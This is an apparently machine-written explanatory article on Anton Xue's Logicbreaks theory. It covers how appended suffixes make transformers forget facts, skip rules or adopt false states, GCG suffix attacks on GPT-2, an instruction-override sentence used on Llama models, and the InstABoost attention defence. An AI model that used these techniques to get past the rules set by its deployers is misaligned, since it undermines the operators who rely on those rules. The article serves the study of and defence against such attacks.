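# Anton Xue's Logicbreaks theory of how language models are made to break rules

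## Who Anton Xue is, and how rule-following becomes a logic problem

Logicbreaks is a mathematical theory of how extra text in a prompt can make a language model break rules given in the same prompt. In *Logicbreaks*, Xue, Khare and colleagues (2025) treat rule-following as logical inference. They prove that a very small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can carry out this inference without error, but that certain material at the end of its input can still make it fail. They also report that attacks on real language models resemble the ones in the proofs, though they call that link only correlational.

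### Career and aims

Anton Xue is a computer scientist who studied ordinary programs before he turned to neural networks. At Yale (2015–2019), he earned a degree in computer science and mathematics and worked with Ruzica Piskac on a symbolic execution engine for the language Haskell. Such a tool runs a program on symbols instead of concrete inputs, so it covers many possible runs at once. His internships also dealt with programs, including the firmware of 3D printers and a compiler that certifies its own output.

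Xue began a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 2019, under Rajeev Alur and Eric Wong, and finished it in 2025. He is now a postdoc at the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning at the University of Texas at Austin. His work there includes code generation. In *AnCoder*, Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) trained models that fill in a program's keywords and variable names first and the remaining text afterwards.

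On his homepage, Xue says his goal is to make AI systems "safe and robust using ideas from formal methods ...". Formal methods is the branch of computer science in which researchers state mathematically what a program must do, then prove that the program does it. In an earlier version of this statement, in a CV, Xue (2024) wrote "interpretable" instead of "robust" and also named control theory. He appears to have given no interviews and made no policy statements on AI risk, so his papers are the main guide to his views.

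Xue makes this case most fully in his dissertation, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025). He argues that engineering trust in a system requires first defining correct behavior, that the definition is useless unless someone can check the system against it, and that even a system that passes the check stays opaque until someone can reliably explain its behavior. Logicbreaks supplies the definition for one kind of behavior, and the rest of the dissertation covers the verification of networks and the reliability of explanations. Xue and Avishree Khare share first authorship of Logicbreaks. Xue developed the theory, with guidance from Surbhi Goel, Wong and Alur, and ran the experiments on small models, while Khare ran those on large ones.

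### Jailbreaks as broken rules

A company that deploys a language model usually puts instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's message. These may concern safety or just tell a customer-service chatbot which procedure to follow. A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model break its rules, whether those rules are in the prompt or come from training. In a typical case, the system prompt forbids help with bombs, and the model refuses when the user asks for it. The user then sends the same request with a suffix, which is added text that may look like gibberish to people, and the model answers.

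Many researchers had already described jailbreaks as subverting rules. Xue and colleagues wanted to explain when and how this works, so they needed an exact definition of "following a rule".

Their starting point is that a safety prompt usually contains a conditional. "Don't talk about building bombs" has no "if", but it means "if the user asks about building bombs, then refuse". On the research blog DebugML, the same team gives a version with two conditions, in which the model should reject the query if the user is not an admin and asks about bomb-building. Each part of such a sentence is a proposition, a statement that is either true or false, so one bit can record it. A rule of the form "if P and Q, then R", with any number of conditions and no "for all" or "there exists", is a propositional Horn rule. Once the instructions have this form, anyone can compute what should follow from them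 and compare it with what the model produced, rather than rely on a judge's impression of whether the model disobeyed.

Text at the end of a prompt can disturb a rule near the beginning through attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. The model first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. It then computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position up to and including it. Each position's score is found by multiplying the query and key entry by entry and adding up the products. A function called softmax converts the scores into weights by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so that all weights are positive and sum to 1. The model mixes a third set of vectors, the values, in proportion to these weights and adds the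 result to the vector at the current position. Because the weights sum to 1, increasing one reduces the total left for the others. Suppose a prompt holds two rules with equal scores, so that each gets half of the attention. If a third item is added with a score higher by 2, it takes about 79 percent, and each rule's share falls to just under 11 percent even though its wording is unchanged.

### Forward chaining in a crafting game

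A refusal takes a single step of reasoning, so it is a poor test of whether a model can follow rules that depend on one another. Xue and colleagues therefore use a task from the video game Minecraft, in which players craft items out of other items. The prompt lists four recipes: a sheep gives wool, wool gives string, a log gives a stick, and string together with a stick gives a fishing rod. The player starts with a sheep and a log, and the model has to work out what the player can make.

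Let A stand for "I have a sheep", B for wool, C for string, D for a log, E for a stick and F for a fishing rod, with "I have it" and "I can create it" treated as the same statement. The rules are A→B, B→C, D→E and C∧E→F, where ∧ means "and", and the known facts are {A, D}. Forward chaining, the textbook method for such problems, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. The proof state is the set of propositions established so far.

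| Step | Proof state | As bits | New at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {A, D} | 100100 | the starting facts |
| 1 | {A, B, D, E} | 110110 | wool and stick |
| 2 | {A, B, C, D, E} | 111110 | string |
| 3 | {A, B, C, D, E, F} | 111111 | fishing rod |

The fishing rod appears only in the third round because its rule requires the string, which appears in the second. A fourth round would add nothing, so the procedure stops. It always stops, because there are only n propositions to add and each round before the last adds at least one.

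The bits matter later, since a neural network works on numbers and not on sets. A rule becomes a pair (α, β), with α marking the conditions and β the conclusion, so that C∧E→F is the pair (001010, 000001). If Γ stands for the whole list of rules and s for the current proof state, one round of forward chaining is

Apply(s) = s ∨ ⋁{β : (α, β) ∈ Γ and α ⊆ s}.

Each round keeps every bit of s and, for each rule whose conditions are all present in s, switches on the bits of its conclusion. The sign ∨ means "or", applied bit by bit. All applicable rules act in the same round, so no order has to be chosen, and every proposition that follows from the rules and facts is eventually derived.

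The same task can be restated as Horn satisfiability, which asks whether a list of propositions can be set to true or false so that a set of Horn-type constraints all hold. Xue and colleagues include the standard proof that each problem converts into the other. The conversion needs one extra proposition that stands for "false". A ban such as "never both P and Q" becomes the rule "if P and Q, then false", and the constraints contradict one another exactly when forward chaining, starting from no facts, arrives at "false". Computers solve such problems in polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The right answer is therefore always easy to compute, and a model's mistakes are easy to check.

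### Three properties that pin down rule-following

A model that reasons step by step produces a sequence of proof states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, where s₀ holds the known facts. Xue and colleagues count the model as correct if its sequence matches the one produced by forward chaining. They split correctness into three properties, each of which can fail at the first step of the crafting example.

- The sequence is **monotone** if no known fact is ever lost: sₜ ⊆ sₜ₊₁ for every step t. Going from {A, D} to {B, D, E} violates this, because the sheep has dropped out.
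- It is **maximal** if every applicable rule is applied: whenever α ⊆ sₜ for a rule (α, β), also β ⊆ sₜ₊₁. Going from {A, D} to {A, B, D} violates this, because the log was there and the stick is missing.
- It is **sound** if nothing appears without a reason: each proposition in sₜ₊₁ was already in sₜ, or is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions held in sₜ. Going from {A, D} to {A, B, D, E, F} violates this, since the player has a fishing rod before there is any string.

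Each of these bad steps breaks one property and respects the other two, so none of the three properties is redundant. A single step can also break all three. The paper's example of unsoundness jumps from {A, D} to {F} alone, which also loses both starting items and skips two applicable rules. Of the theory's three attacks, fact amnesia targets monotonicity, rule suppression targets maximality, and state coercion targets soundness.

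Maximality requires a model to apply every rule as soon as it can. A model that derived the wool in the first step and the stick only in the second could still end with all six items, but its sequence would not be maximal, because the rule D→E could have been applied in the first step. Language models normally write out one craft at a time, so they would fail this test even when their final answer is right. In the experiments on such models, Xue and colleagues instead use a simpler test of whether anything derivable is missing from the output.

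Theorem 2.3 of the paper states that a sequence has all three properties if and only if forward chaining produces it, so no wrong sequence can have all three. Every sequence that forward chaining produces has the properties because the formula for Apply keeps the old facts, adds the conclusion of every rule that applies, and adds nothing else. The proof of the converse starts with any sequence that has the three properties and considers one step, from sₜ to sₜ₊₁.

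By soundness, every fact in sₜ₊₁ is either already in sₜ or the conclusion of a rule whose conditions hold in sₜ, so sₜ₊₁ ⊆ Apply(sₜ). By monotonicity, sₜ₊₁ contains all of sₜ, and by maximality it contains the conclusion of every such rule, so Apply(sₜ) ⊆ sₜ₊₁. The two sets are therefore equal. Since the sequence starts from the known facts, as forward chaining does, it matches forward chaining at every step.

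In the example, soundness allows the first new state to contain at most A, B, D and E. Monotonicity requires A and D, and maximality requires B and E, so the state must be {A, B, D, E}.

This theorem is easy to prove, and it concerns a definition rather than a neural network. It provides an exhaustive list of failures. Any sequence that departs from forward chaining must, at the first wrong step, have lost a fact, skipped a rule or added something unsupported. An attacker who can cause each of these can cause every basic kind of failure, at least for rules that the logic can express.

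### What the logic leaves out

Many rules cannot be expressed directly in propositional Horn logic because it has no quantifiers, the "for all" and "there exists" of ordinary mathematics. An instruction such as "never reveal any customer's address" applies to all customers, so it has to be written as a separate rule for each one, which works if the list is finite and known in advance. Quantifiers cannot simply be added because, as Xue and colleagues point out, applying all the rules at once may then generate infinitely many new facts. For example, given one known person, the rule "every person has a mother, who is a person" generates an endless line of ancestors.

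Exceptions are also awkward to express as Horn rules, which fire only on what is true. In "refuse, unless the user is an admin", the refusal depends on something being false. The version on DebugML handles this by making "the user is not an admin" a separate proposition, which someone must then supply as a fact. Conclusions also stay in the proof state permanently, so a later message cannot cancel an earlier instruction, even where a developer would want it to.

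The theory also assumes that the model has already extracted the correct facts from the prompt. Xue and colleagues require the sequence in their formal attack problem to start from the true facts, so the attacker may corrupt the inference but not the starting facts. Real jailbreaks often target those starting facts. A user who wraps a forbidden request in a story or a code hopes that the model will never register "the user is asking about bombs", so that the refusal rule won't apply.

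The theory covers only rules in the prompt, which is its largest omission for AI safety. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may refuse a question about bombs even without a system prompt. That refusal comes from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the input contains no rule to translate into a pair (α, β) and no rule text for a suffix to draw attention away from. Xue lists the interaction between prompt rules and trained ones as future work, along with extending the theory to richer logics that include quantifiers or statements about time.

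## What the proofs show about a small transformer

For rules that do appear in the prompt, Xue and colleagues prove that the same one-layer transformer can both infer correctly and fail to do so. They set all its weights by hand, so it is called the constructed reasoner to distinguish it from trained networks.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper gives the transformer's size. For n propositions, it needs one attention head (one set of query, key and value weights), vectors of 2n numbers, and a feedforward part of width 8n. The feedforward part processes each position separately, after attention has mixed the positions. The crafting example has six items, so the vectors have 12 numbers and the feedforward part has width 48.

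### How the constructed reasoner applies rules

The input is a stack of row vectors, one for each rule. The row for a rule (α, β) holds the n condition bits followed by the n conclusion bits. The last row, (0, s), encodes the current proof state s as a rule with no conditions, so its conclusions always hold. The model's answer comes from this last position.

The model first has to find the rules whose conditions all hold. Attention scores come from multiplying and adding, so the test has to use only these operations. Xue and colleagues compute (s − 1)·α, which means they subtract 1 from every bit of s, multiply the result by α entry by entry, and add up the products. Each missing condition contributes −1 and everything else contributes 0, so the total is 0 exactly when the rule applies. The query weights, together with a constant vector called the query bias, produce s − 1. The key weights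 pick out α and multiply it by a large number λ. Rows whose rules apply therefore score 0, and all others score −λ or lower.

Softmax then splits nearly all the attention equally among the applicable rows. The value weights keep only the conclusion half of each row and multiply it by another constant, μ. If m rows apply, each one adds about μ/m to every proposition it concludes. The table shows this for μ = 6 and the state {A, D}, where s − 1 is (0, −1, −1, 0, −1, −1).

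| Row | Conditions | Conclusions | (s − 1)·α | Share of attention | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 100000 | 010000 | 0 | 1/3 | 2 to B |
| B→C | 010000 | 001000 | −1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| D→E | 000100 | 000010 | 0 | 1/3 | 2 to E |
| C∧E→F | 001010 | 000001 | −2 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| state {A, D} | 000000 | 100100 | 0 | 1/3 | 2 each to A and D |

The layer adds these contributions to the last row, which already has a 1 for A and a 1 for D. The totals are 3 for A and D, 2 for B and E, and practically 0 for C and F. A little attention still goes to rules that don't apply. With λ = 10, for example, C receives about 0.00009 from the rule B→C.

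The feedforward part turns these totals back into bits. It maps totals up to 1/3 to 0 and totals from 2/3 upwards to 1, with a straight line in between. This takes four units per entry, each of which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Two units build the step from 0 to 1, and the other two subtract the original total, which the layer would otherwise add back in. The result is 110110, or {A, B, D, E}, the same as in forward chaining.

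The model then appends the new state as another row and runs again. In the second round, five rows apply, each contributing 1.2, and the string appears. In the third round, all seven rows apply, so the fishing rod gets a total of 6/7, or about 0.86, which still rounds to 1.

Theorem 3.1 holds only up to a maximum input length because this contribution falls as more rows apply. With μ = 6, the contribution is 2/3 when nine rows apply, which is the limit for safe rounding. With eighteen rows it is 1/3, and the model drops every new conclusion. A larger μ allows more rows but also magnifies the leak, so λ has to grow too. Suitable values of μ and λ exist for any length chosen in advance, but no single choice works for all lengths.

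Such limits are common in this kind of work. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, a manual of hand-set transformer weights that Xue co-wrote, Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) allow weights to depend on a maximum length. They ask researchers to state how much computation this dependence takes, because without any constraint a construction could "solve" problems that no computer program can solve. Logicbreaks is far from that case, since only two constants, λ and μ, change with the length.

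### Adding where logic takes "or"

Forward chaining combines conclusions with "or", while the constructed reasoner adds them and rounds. The two methods agree as long as every entry is 0 or 1. But adding a negative number can cancel a positive one and so turn a true proposition false, which "or" can never do.

Theorem 3.3 uses this to construct three attacks. Each requires the attacker to append only two rows, which may contain any real numbers. The first row causes the error. The second is a copy of the true state, and it must come last because the model forms its query from the last row. In the list below, κ is a sufficiently large positive number.

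- **Fact amnesia** adds the row (0, −κδ), where δ is the set of known facts to erase.
- **Rule suppression** adds the row (α, −β), where (α, β) is the rule to disable.
- **State coercion** adds the row (0, κ(2g − 1)), where g is the state the attacker wants. This puts κ on every proposition in g and −κ on all the others.

In the crafting example, the attack row always applies because its conditions are either empty or true. Five rows now apply: A→B, D→E, the state, the attack row and the copy of the state. Each has a weight of 6/5 = 1.2. The next table gives the totals before rounding, with κ = 4 for fact amnesia and state coercion.

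| Attack | A | B | C | D | E | F | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | {A, B, D, E} |
| fact amnesia on A | −1.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0 | {B, D, E} |
| rule suppression on D→E | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 | {A, B, D} |
| state coercion to {F} | −1.4 | −3.6 | −4.8 | −1.4 | −3.6 | 4.8 | {F} |

In the fact amnesia attack, the total for A is 1 + 1.2(2 − κ). The 1 is the value already in the last row, the 2 comes from the state and its copy, and κ comes from the attack row. Any κ above about 2.6 makes the total less than 1/3, and κ = 4 makes it −1.4. The sheep therefore disappears from the proof state, although the wool made from it appears in the same step. The theorem covers only this first step, but in the example the sheep stays missing because the attack row remains in the input. The next states are {B, C, D, E} and {B, C, D, E, F}, so the model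 still derives the fishing rod.

Rule suppression also blocks later rules that depend on the suppressed one. The row (D, −E) applies whenever D→E does and subtracts exactly what that rule adds, so E, the stick, stays at 0. Without the stick, the rule for the fishing rod never applies, and the sequence stops at {A, B, C, D}. The attack works only if the target rule would add something new, since a stick the player already had would stay in the state. It would also fail here if another applicable rule produced a stick, because one negative row cannot cancel two positive rows of the same size.

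State coercion overwrites the whole state. As printed, the theorem allows any target other than the correct next state, which is slightly too broad. A target of {A} alone would lose the log and skip two rules, but it would not violate soundness because it would contain nothing unsupported. To violate soundness, the target has to include something that does not follow, such as the fishing rod.

An attacker can break soundness without negative numbers. The ordinary row (0, F) encodes the fact that the player has a fishing rod, and the constructed reasoner accepts it because nothing in the input marks which rows come from the developer and which from the attacker. The other two properties are harder to break. If no entry is negative, a known fact's total starts at 1 and cannot fall, and a rule fails to fire only when the input exceeds the maximum length. So fact amnesia requires rows with negative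 entries, which encode no rule or fact, and so does rule suppression on inputs of permitted length. Theorems 3.1 and 3.3 are compatible because the guarantee of correct inference covers only inputs made of zeros and ones.

### Drawing attention away from a rule

Rule suppression in Theorem 3.3 works by subtracting the rule's effect, not by drawing attention away from the rule. The share of attention on D→E falls from 1/3 to 1/5, but so does the share on every other applicable row.

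In a 2024 version of the paper, Xue and colleagues used a distracting row instead. Its conclusion half was all zeros, and its condition half had a large negative entry for every proposition that the target rule did not require. Each of those propositions that is still unknown adds to the row's score, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Ordinary rows never score above 0, so this row receives nearly all the attention and contributes nothing. This disables the target rule and all the others, so in the crafting example the state would remain {A, D}.

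Theorem 3.4 extends the idea of distraction to networks with the same architecture but different weights. In such a network, the last row's score for a row (α, β) is a·α + b·β, where the vectors a and b depend on the current state and the weights. The attacker keeps −β as the conclusion half and uses t·a, a large multiple of a, as the condition half. The score then includes t times the squared length of a, so unless a is zero, the score exceeds the target rule's when t is large enough.

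To exclude that case, Xue and colleagues assume that a certain block of the matrix formed from the query and key weights is non-singular, meaning that it never turns a nonzero vector into zero. The printed proof mistakenly computes the score that the rule's row gives to the state's row, instead of the reverse, and so places the assumption on the wrong block. It also omits the query bias. In the dissertation, Xue shows that the block named in the theorem can take any values without changing the constructed reasoner's output, so a condition on that block cannot matter. The argument works for the opposite block, as long as the bias does not exactly cancel the state's contribution. In the constructed reasoner, a equals λ(s − 1), which is nonzero until every proposition is known.

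Xue and colleagues call the assumption mild because training rarely produces an exactly singular matrix. A nearly singular block could still make the quantity *a* tiny for some states, and the attack row would then need enormous entries.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem compares only the attention on two rows. It does not prove that the output changes, because the output also depends on the value weights and the feedforward part. Distraction alone also cannot single out a rule in a model with one head and one layer, because an added row shrinks the attention shares of all existing rows by the same factor. Only the −β in the attack row is specific to the target.

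### How far the proofs reach

The theorems show that a model can follow every ordinary set of rules perfectly and still be manipulated. The constructed reasoner correctly applies any rules and facts within its length limit, but adding two rows to its input makes it reason incorrectly.

The proofs do not show that trained models reason in this way. Theorem 3.1 proves that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. It also does not prove that a narrower network must fail. The evidence for that comes from experiments by Xue and colleagues, in which trained networks with vectors shorter than 2n often performed poorly.

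The attacks also depend on the network having just one layer. Its attention sums the input before the feedforward part rounds anything, so negative entries enter the sum. An extra layer in front could prevent this by first turning every negative entry into 0. Its attention step would have its value weights set to zero, which, as Yang and colleagues explain, passes the input through unchanged. Its feedforward part could then use the constructed reasoner's own rounding step. The row (0, −κA) would become an empty rule, and (D, −E) would become a rule with no conclusion. An attacker could still insert false facts, but could no longer erase a true one or cancel a rule on an input of permitted length. The proofs therefore expose a weakness in one way of following rules, which a slightly deeper network can avoid.

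Xue and colleagues also leave out layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each vector so that its entries have a fixed mean and variance. They do this for simplicity and argue that the omission gives the model no extra expressive power. But it makes the attacks easier, because after normalization the row (0, −κA) would be practically the same for every κ, so increasing κ would no longer help.

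Xue and colleagues point out that an attacker can repeat a row instead of making it larger. In the crafting example, three copies of (0, −A) raise the number of applicable rows to seven and bring the total for A to 1 + (6/7)(2 − 3), or about 0.14, which rounds to 0. The researchers use repetition against trained networks, which do have normalization.

Normalization would also disturb the encoding of facts as zeros and ones, because the mean and variance of a row depend on how many facts are true. Yang and colleagues describe how to avoid this by storing each truth value as a pair of numbers, (+1, −1) for false and (−1, +1) for true. This keeps the mean and variance fixed but doubles the number of entries.

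The hardest assumption to carry over to real language models is that an attacker can insert any vector as an attack row. A chatbot user can only type text, and training has already fixed each token's vector. Xue and colleagues reply that the zeros and ones are a simplification of a model's internal vectors, and that some tokens may play the role of negative values. This is plausible, since the vectors in real models are full of negative numbers, but a negative number in a token's vector need not count against any particular fact. Only experiments on a particular model can show whether some piece of text acts like the row (0, −κδ).

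## What experiments on trained models and real jailbreaks show

Xue and colleagues tested whether trained models fail in the way the proofs describe. They began with small networks that differ from the constructed reasoner mainly in that their weights were learned through training. They then attacked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the chat models Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024). The results are clearest for the small networks and get harder to interpret as the models become more realistic.

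### Small networks with trained weights

Xue and colleagues built these small networks, called learned reasoners, by reducing GPT-2's design to one layer and one attention head while keeping its layer normalization. The inputs are still rows of numbers, so an attacker can add any row.

Each training problem contained 32 rules and one known fact, A. Six rules always had the same structure: A gives B, C and D; B and C together give E; C and D give F; E and F give G. The other 26 were random, except that each required a proposition that never became true, so they never applied. The networks learned to predict all three steps with high accuracy, but they may have learned only this one structure. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that the networks learned to reason correctly.

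The attacks from Theorem 3.3 failed with a single attack row because of layer normalization. With repeated rows, fact amnesia and rule suppression succeeded at high rates. An attack counted as a success only if all three predicted states matched the wrong states the attacker intended. By this measure, more copies did not always help, because they also caused errors the attacker had not planned. When Xue and colleagues counted any wrong output as a success, the rate mostly rose with the number of copies.

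State coercion did not transfer to the trained networks, even when the suffix was repeated. With more copies of the suffix, the networks' answers to different problems grew more alike, but they did not match the answer the attacker wanted. The suffix could outweigh the problem without controlling the result, so a large entry in the right place does not control these networks the way it controls the constructed reasoner.

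Xue and colleagues then had an optimization procedure choose the numbers in a two-row suffix. This worked for all three attacks, though less reliably for state coercion:

| Number of propositions | Fact amnesia | Rule suppression | State coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The optimized suffixes partly resemble those in the proofs. With 64 propositions, entries in the fact amnesia suffixes averaged 0.77 in size for the facts to be erased and 0.11 elsewhere. Entries in the state coercion suffixes averaged 3.89, compared with 0.05 in the original input. These averages ignore sign, so they do not show whether the entries were negative, as the theory requires. Under rule suppression, attention on the target rule fell from 0.29 to 0.16. Xue and colleagues give no figures for the other rules,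 which may have lost just as much.

### Text attacks on GPT-2

To test attacks made of text, Xue and colleagues trained three copies of the full 12-layer GPT-2 on Minecraft crafting problems. The problems needed at most one, three or five steps, and each copy solved more than 85 percent of its test problems. They then searched for attack suffixes with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which automatically swaps tokens in a suffix to make a chosen output more likely.

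The next table gives each attack's success rate over 100 samples. The figures in brackets come from a looser test, which checks only that the targeted step is missing. Fact amnesia targets an intermediate item, so it does not apply to one-step problems.

| Maximum steps | Fact amnesia | Rule suppression | State coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.29 (0.46) | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.14 (0.37) | 0.23 (0.33) | 1.00 |
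| 5 | 0.21 (0.45) | 0.11 (0.21) | 1.00 |

State coercion, the weakest attack on the small networks, always succeeded here, but its test was easier than those for the other two attacks. The perfect score is therefore better evidence that GCG works than that the theory is right. State coercion counted as a success if the output began with one particular false statement, and making a model begin with chosen words is what GCG does. The other two attacks succeeded only if the model left out certain steps and still wrote all the remaining ones correctly. For those two attacks, Xue and colleagues also searched for suffixes that would work on several prompts at once, while each state coercion suffix had to work on only one.

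The models got up to 15 percent of ordinary test problems wrong, so some of the missing steps in the looser count may be mistakes they would have made anyway.

### Do the suffixes work as the theory says?

Xue and colleagues looked for three signs that the successful attacks on GPT-2 resemble the ones in the proofs: words in the suffix, attention on the suppressed rule, and facts they could read from the model's internal vectors.

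The theory's suffixes have large entries for the facts under attack, so the text versions might contain the names of the corresponding items. On average, the suffixes contained about two thirds of the relevant item words for fact amnesia and slightly more than half for state coercion. Xue and colleagues weakened the attacks by replacing these words with "and". Success fell to between 0.02 and 0.10 for state coercion. For fact amnesia it was 0.25 and 0.22, which is higher than the original success rates of 0.14 and 0.21, so the rates after replacement make sense only as shares of the attacks that had already worked.

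Xue and colleagues searched only the tokens that occur in the Minecraft dataset, which is full of item names, so the overlap should be compared with that from a random choice among those tokens. They don't report that comparison. They consider the overlap significant because GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a random search would be unlikely to find so many of the right ones.

The overlap also has a simpler explanation. Language models tend to repeat words from their prompt, so a search for text that makes a certain output more likely will often choose words from that output, even if the theory is wrong. The match with the theory is also loose for fact amnesia, because the attack row in the proof has a negative entry for the erased fact, while the suffix only mentions the item.

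The evidence on attention looks stronger. In 100 successful rule suppression attacks, attention on the target rule was lower with the suffix than without it in nearly every layer of all three models. The largest drops were in layers 6 to 8, where attention fell from 0.78–1.00 to 0.07–0.32.

However, much of this drop could come from how Xue and colleagues measured attention. For each layer, they took the highest attention that any head gave to any token of the rule at any point in the answer. A model that follows the rule writes out the rule's conclusion and probably attends to the rule while doing so. After a successful attack, the model never writes that step, so this peak would be missing. The lower attention could therefore be a result of skipping the rule rather than the cause.

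Another limitation is that Xue and colleagues compared prompts with and without the attack suffix but report no control test with a harmless suffix of the same length. Any added text can take attention away from the rule, so part of the drop in attention may have nothing to do with the attack. They say more experiments are needed to confirm what these layers do.

Xue and colleagues looked for the third sign using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal vectors. They trained 48 probes to predict which items the player could make, one for each combination of GPT-2's 12 layers and four problem sizes, from 32 to 256 craftable items. Probes on deeper layers were more accurate, and accuracy fell as the number of items grew. When an attack suffix was present, the probes' predictions tended to match the attacker's false state instead of the true one.

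This supports the assumption that a model's vectors can encode facts in a form close to separate bits. But the probes read the vectors after the model had finished writing its answer, when the list of items was already in the text. They show that the information is present at that point, but they don't show that the model used it to apply the rules.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Xue and colleagues lacked the computing power to fine-tune the Llama models, so they wrote 15 prompts by hand. Each contained a rule about a harmless subject, such as a fixed reply whenever the user asks about cats, followed by a question that should trigger the rule. They avoided typical safety topics so that the models' safety training would not affect the result.

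Xue and colleagues tried GCG on five of these prompts, and in four cases it found no suffix that suppressed the rule. A plain sentence telling the model to disregard its instructions worked on all 15 prompts, so they measured attention with that sentence in the prompt instead of a GCG suffix. Attention on the rule fell in all 32 layers of Llama 3 and in 31 of the 32 layers of Llama 2. In one layer of Llama 3, it fell from 0.98 to 0.44.

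This is weaker evidence for the theory than the GPT-2 results. The sentence was not derived from the proofs or found by a search, and a model may have followed it only because it was the most recent instruction. The problem with the attention measure is also worse here. A model that follows the rule copies its reply word for word from the rule, so we should expect high attention on those words, while a model that answers the question has nothing to copy from there.

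Experiments that change attention directly can test whether it causes the failure. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found that GCG jailbreaks generally fail when the model cannot draw on the suffix just before it answers. Weakening the strongest attention links at that point at least halved attack success on three models from 2024, with little loss of ability. These results support a causal role for attention in jailbreaks, but they concern refusals that come from safety training and do not test how rules given in the prompt fail.

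### Strengthening attention to instructions

If a loss of attention to a rule helps to break it, extra attention might protect it. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea within the Logicbreaks model and tests it on real language models. Xue's co-author Eric Wong also worked on the paper.

The InstABoost method adds a constant B to the attention score of every instruction token, in all heads and layers. This multiplies each instruction token's weight by e^B before softmax divides by the total. A developer with access to the model's internals can use the method without retraining, but someone typing into a chatbot can't use it.

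In the fact amnesia example, five rows apply with a weight of 1.2 each, two of which are instruction rules, A→B and D→E. Setting e^B = 21 (B is about 3) raises the softmax total from 5 to 2 × 21 + 3 = 45. Each instruction rule then has a weight of 6 × 21/45 = 2.8, and each of the other rows has a weight of 6/45, or about 0.13.

| | No boost | e^B = 21 |
|---|---|---|
| weight of each instruction rule | 1.2 | 2.8 |
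| weight of each other applicable row | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| total for A under fact amnesia with κ = 4 | −1.4 | 0.73 |
| κ needed to erase A | 2.6 | 7 |
| κ needed to suppress D→E | 0.7 | 18.5 |

The total for A is now 1 + 0.13 × (2 − 4), or about 0.73, which rounds to 1, so the attack with κ = 4 no longer erases the sheep.

For m applicable instruction rules and k other applicable rows, Guardieiro and colleagues prove a lower bound on the κ that fact amnesia or state coercion requires. Boosting increases this bound by the factor

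(m·e^B + k)/(m + k),

which is 45/5 = 9 in the example. The bound rises from 0.56 to 5, but the κ needed to erase A rises only from about 2.6 to 7. In both cases, 2 units of κ go into cancelling the two rows that assert A, and boosting does not change that part. Rule suppression has a different bound, which is the one in the last row of the table. It rises more steeply because the attack row has to cancel a rule that boosting has made stronger.

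The factor shrinks when other rows outnumber the instructions. With 2 instruction rules and 30 other rows, it is only 2.25. The number of other rows also grows during normal reasoning, since the model adds a state row after each step.

Boosting weakens harmless text as well as attacks. Suppose the user replaces the attack row with a genuine recipe saying that a log gives planks. The recipe applies, but it adds only 0.13 to the total for planks, which rounds to 0, so the model ignores a recipe it would have followed without boosting.

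Guardieiro and colleagues prove that harmless rules still work if μ/(m·e^B + k) is at least 2/3, ignoring the little attention that goes to rules that don't apply. In the example, this means raising μ from 6 to 30. But the κ needed to erase A then drops to 3, close to the 2.6 that was enough without boosting.

This conflict arises whenever the condition for harmless rules holds, because the lower bound on κ for fact amnesia and state coercion is then at most 1, the size of an ordinary entry. Boosting does not distinguish harmless rows from malicious ones, so if a harmless row can add a fact, a malicious row can too. Rule suppression remains difficult, requiring a κ of 20.5 in the example. In this model, boosting can therefore protect instruction rules from suppression while the user's harmless rules still work, but it does much less to protect the facts to which the instruction rules apply.

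Attacks on a learned reasoner became harder with a larger B, as the theory predicts. Fact amnesia and rule suppression needed more copies of the attack row, and repeated state coercion rows took longer to overwhelm the input. Accuracy on problems without an attack fell only from 99.6 to 99.3 percent at B = 2.5, but these problems contained no separate rules from a user, so they could not show whether harmless rules were lost.

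Guardieiro and colleagues also tested InstABoost on 15 tasks, mainly with Llama 3. The table shows how often the model followed the instruction.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Instruction alone | With InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing an emotion | 6 | 69.3% | 88.0% |
| Seeking power or wealth | 4 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| "Jailbreak" | 2 | 0% | 59.4% |
| Answering questions correctly | 2 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
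| Avoiding toxic language | 1 | 64.0% | 62.0% |

Boosting helped most where the instruction alone left room for improvement in the model's style or willingness. It did not make the model more accurate, and the small drop on toxic language is within the margin of error. Guardieiro and colleagues state that InstABoost matches or outperforms every other method they tried, but their detailed results include exceptions. For example, adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state made the model express joy in 90 percent of answers, compared with 66 percent for InstABoost.

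SpotLight, which forces a minimum share of attention onto the instruction, did better on the emotion tasks overall, at 92.7 percent. At high settings, however, it made the model stop answering the question. When asked to define art while sounding sad, the model wrote only about being sad. As in the planks example, too much attention on the instruction left too little for the user's text.

In the "jailbreak" tasks, the instruction is to comply with harmful requests, and a harmful answer counts as a success. Boosting therefore strengthens whatever instruction it is applied to, including a harmful one. None of the 15 tasks tests a boosted safety rule against a suffix designed to break it, so the evidence that boosting makes such attacks harder comes only from the proofs and the learned reasoner.

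## Certificates for trained networks: explanations, sensitivity and reasoning chains

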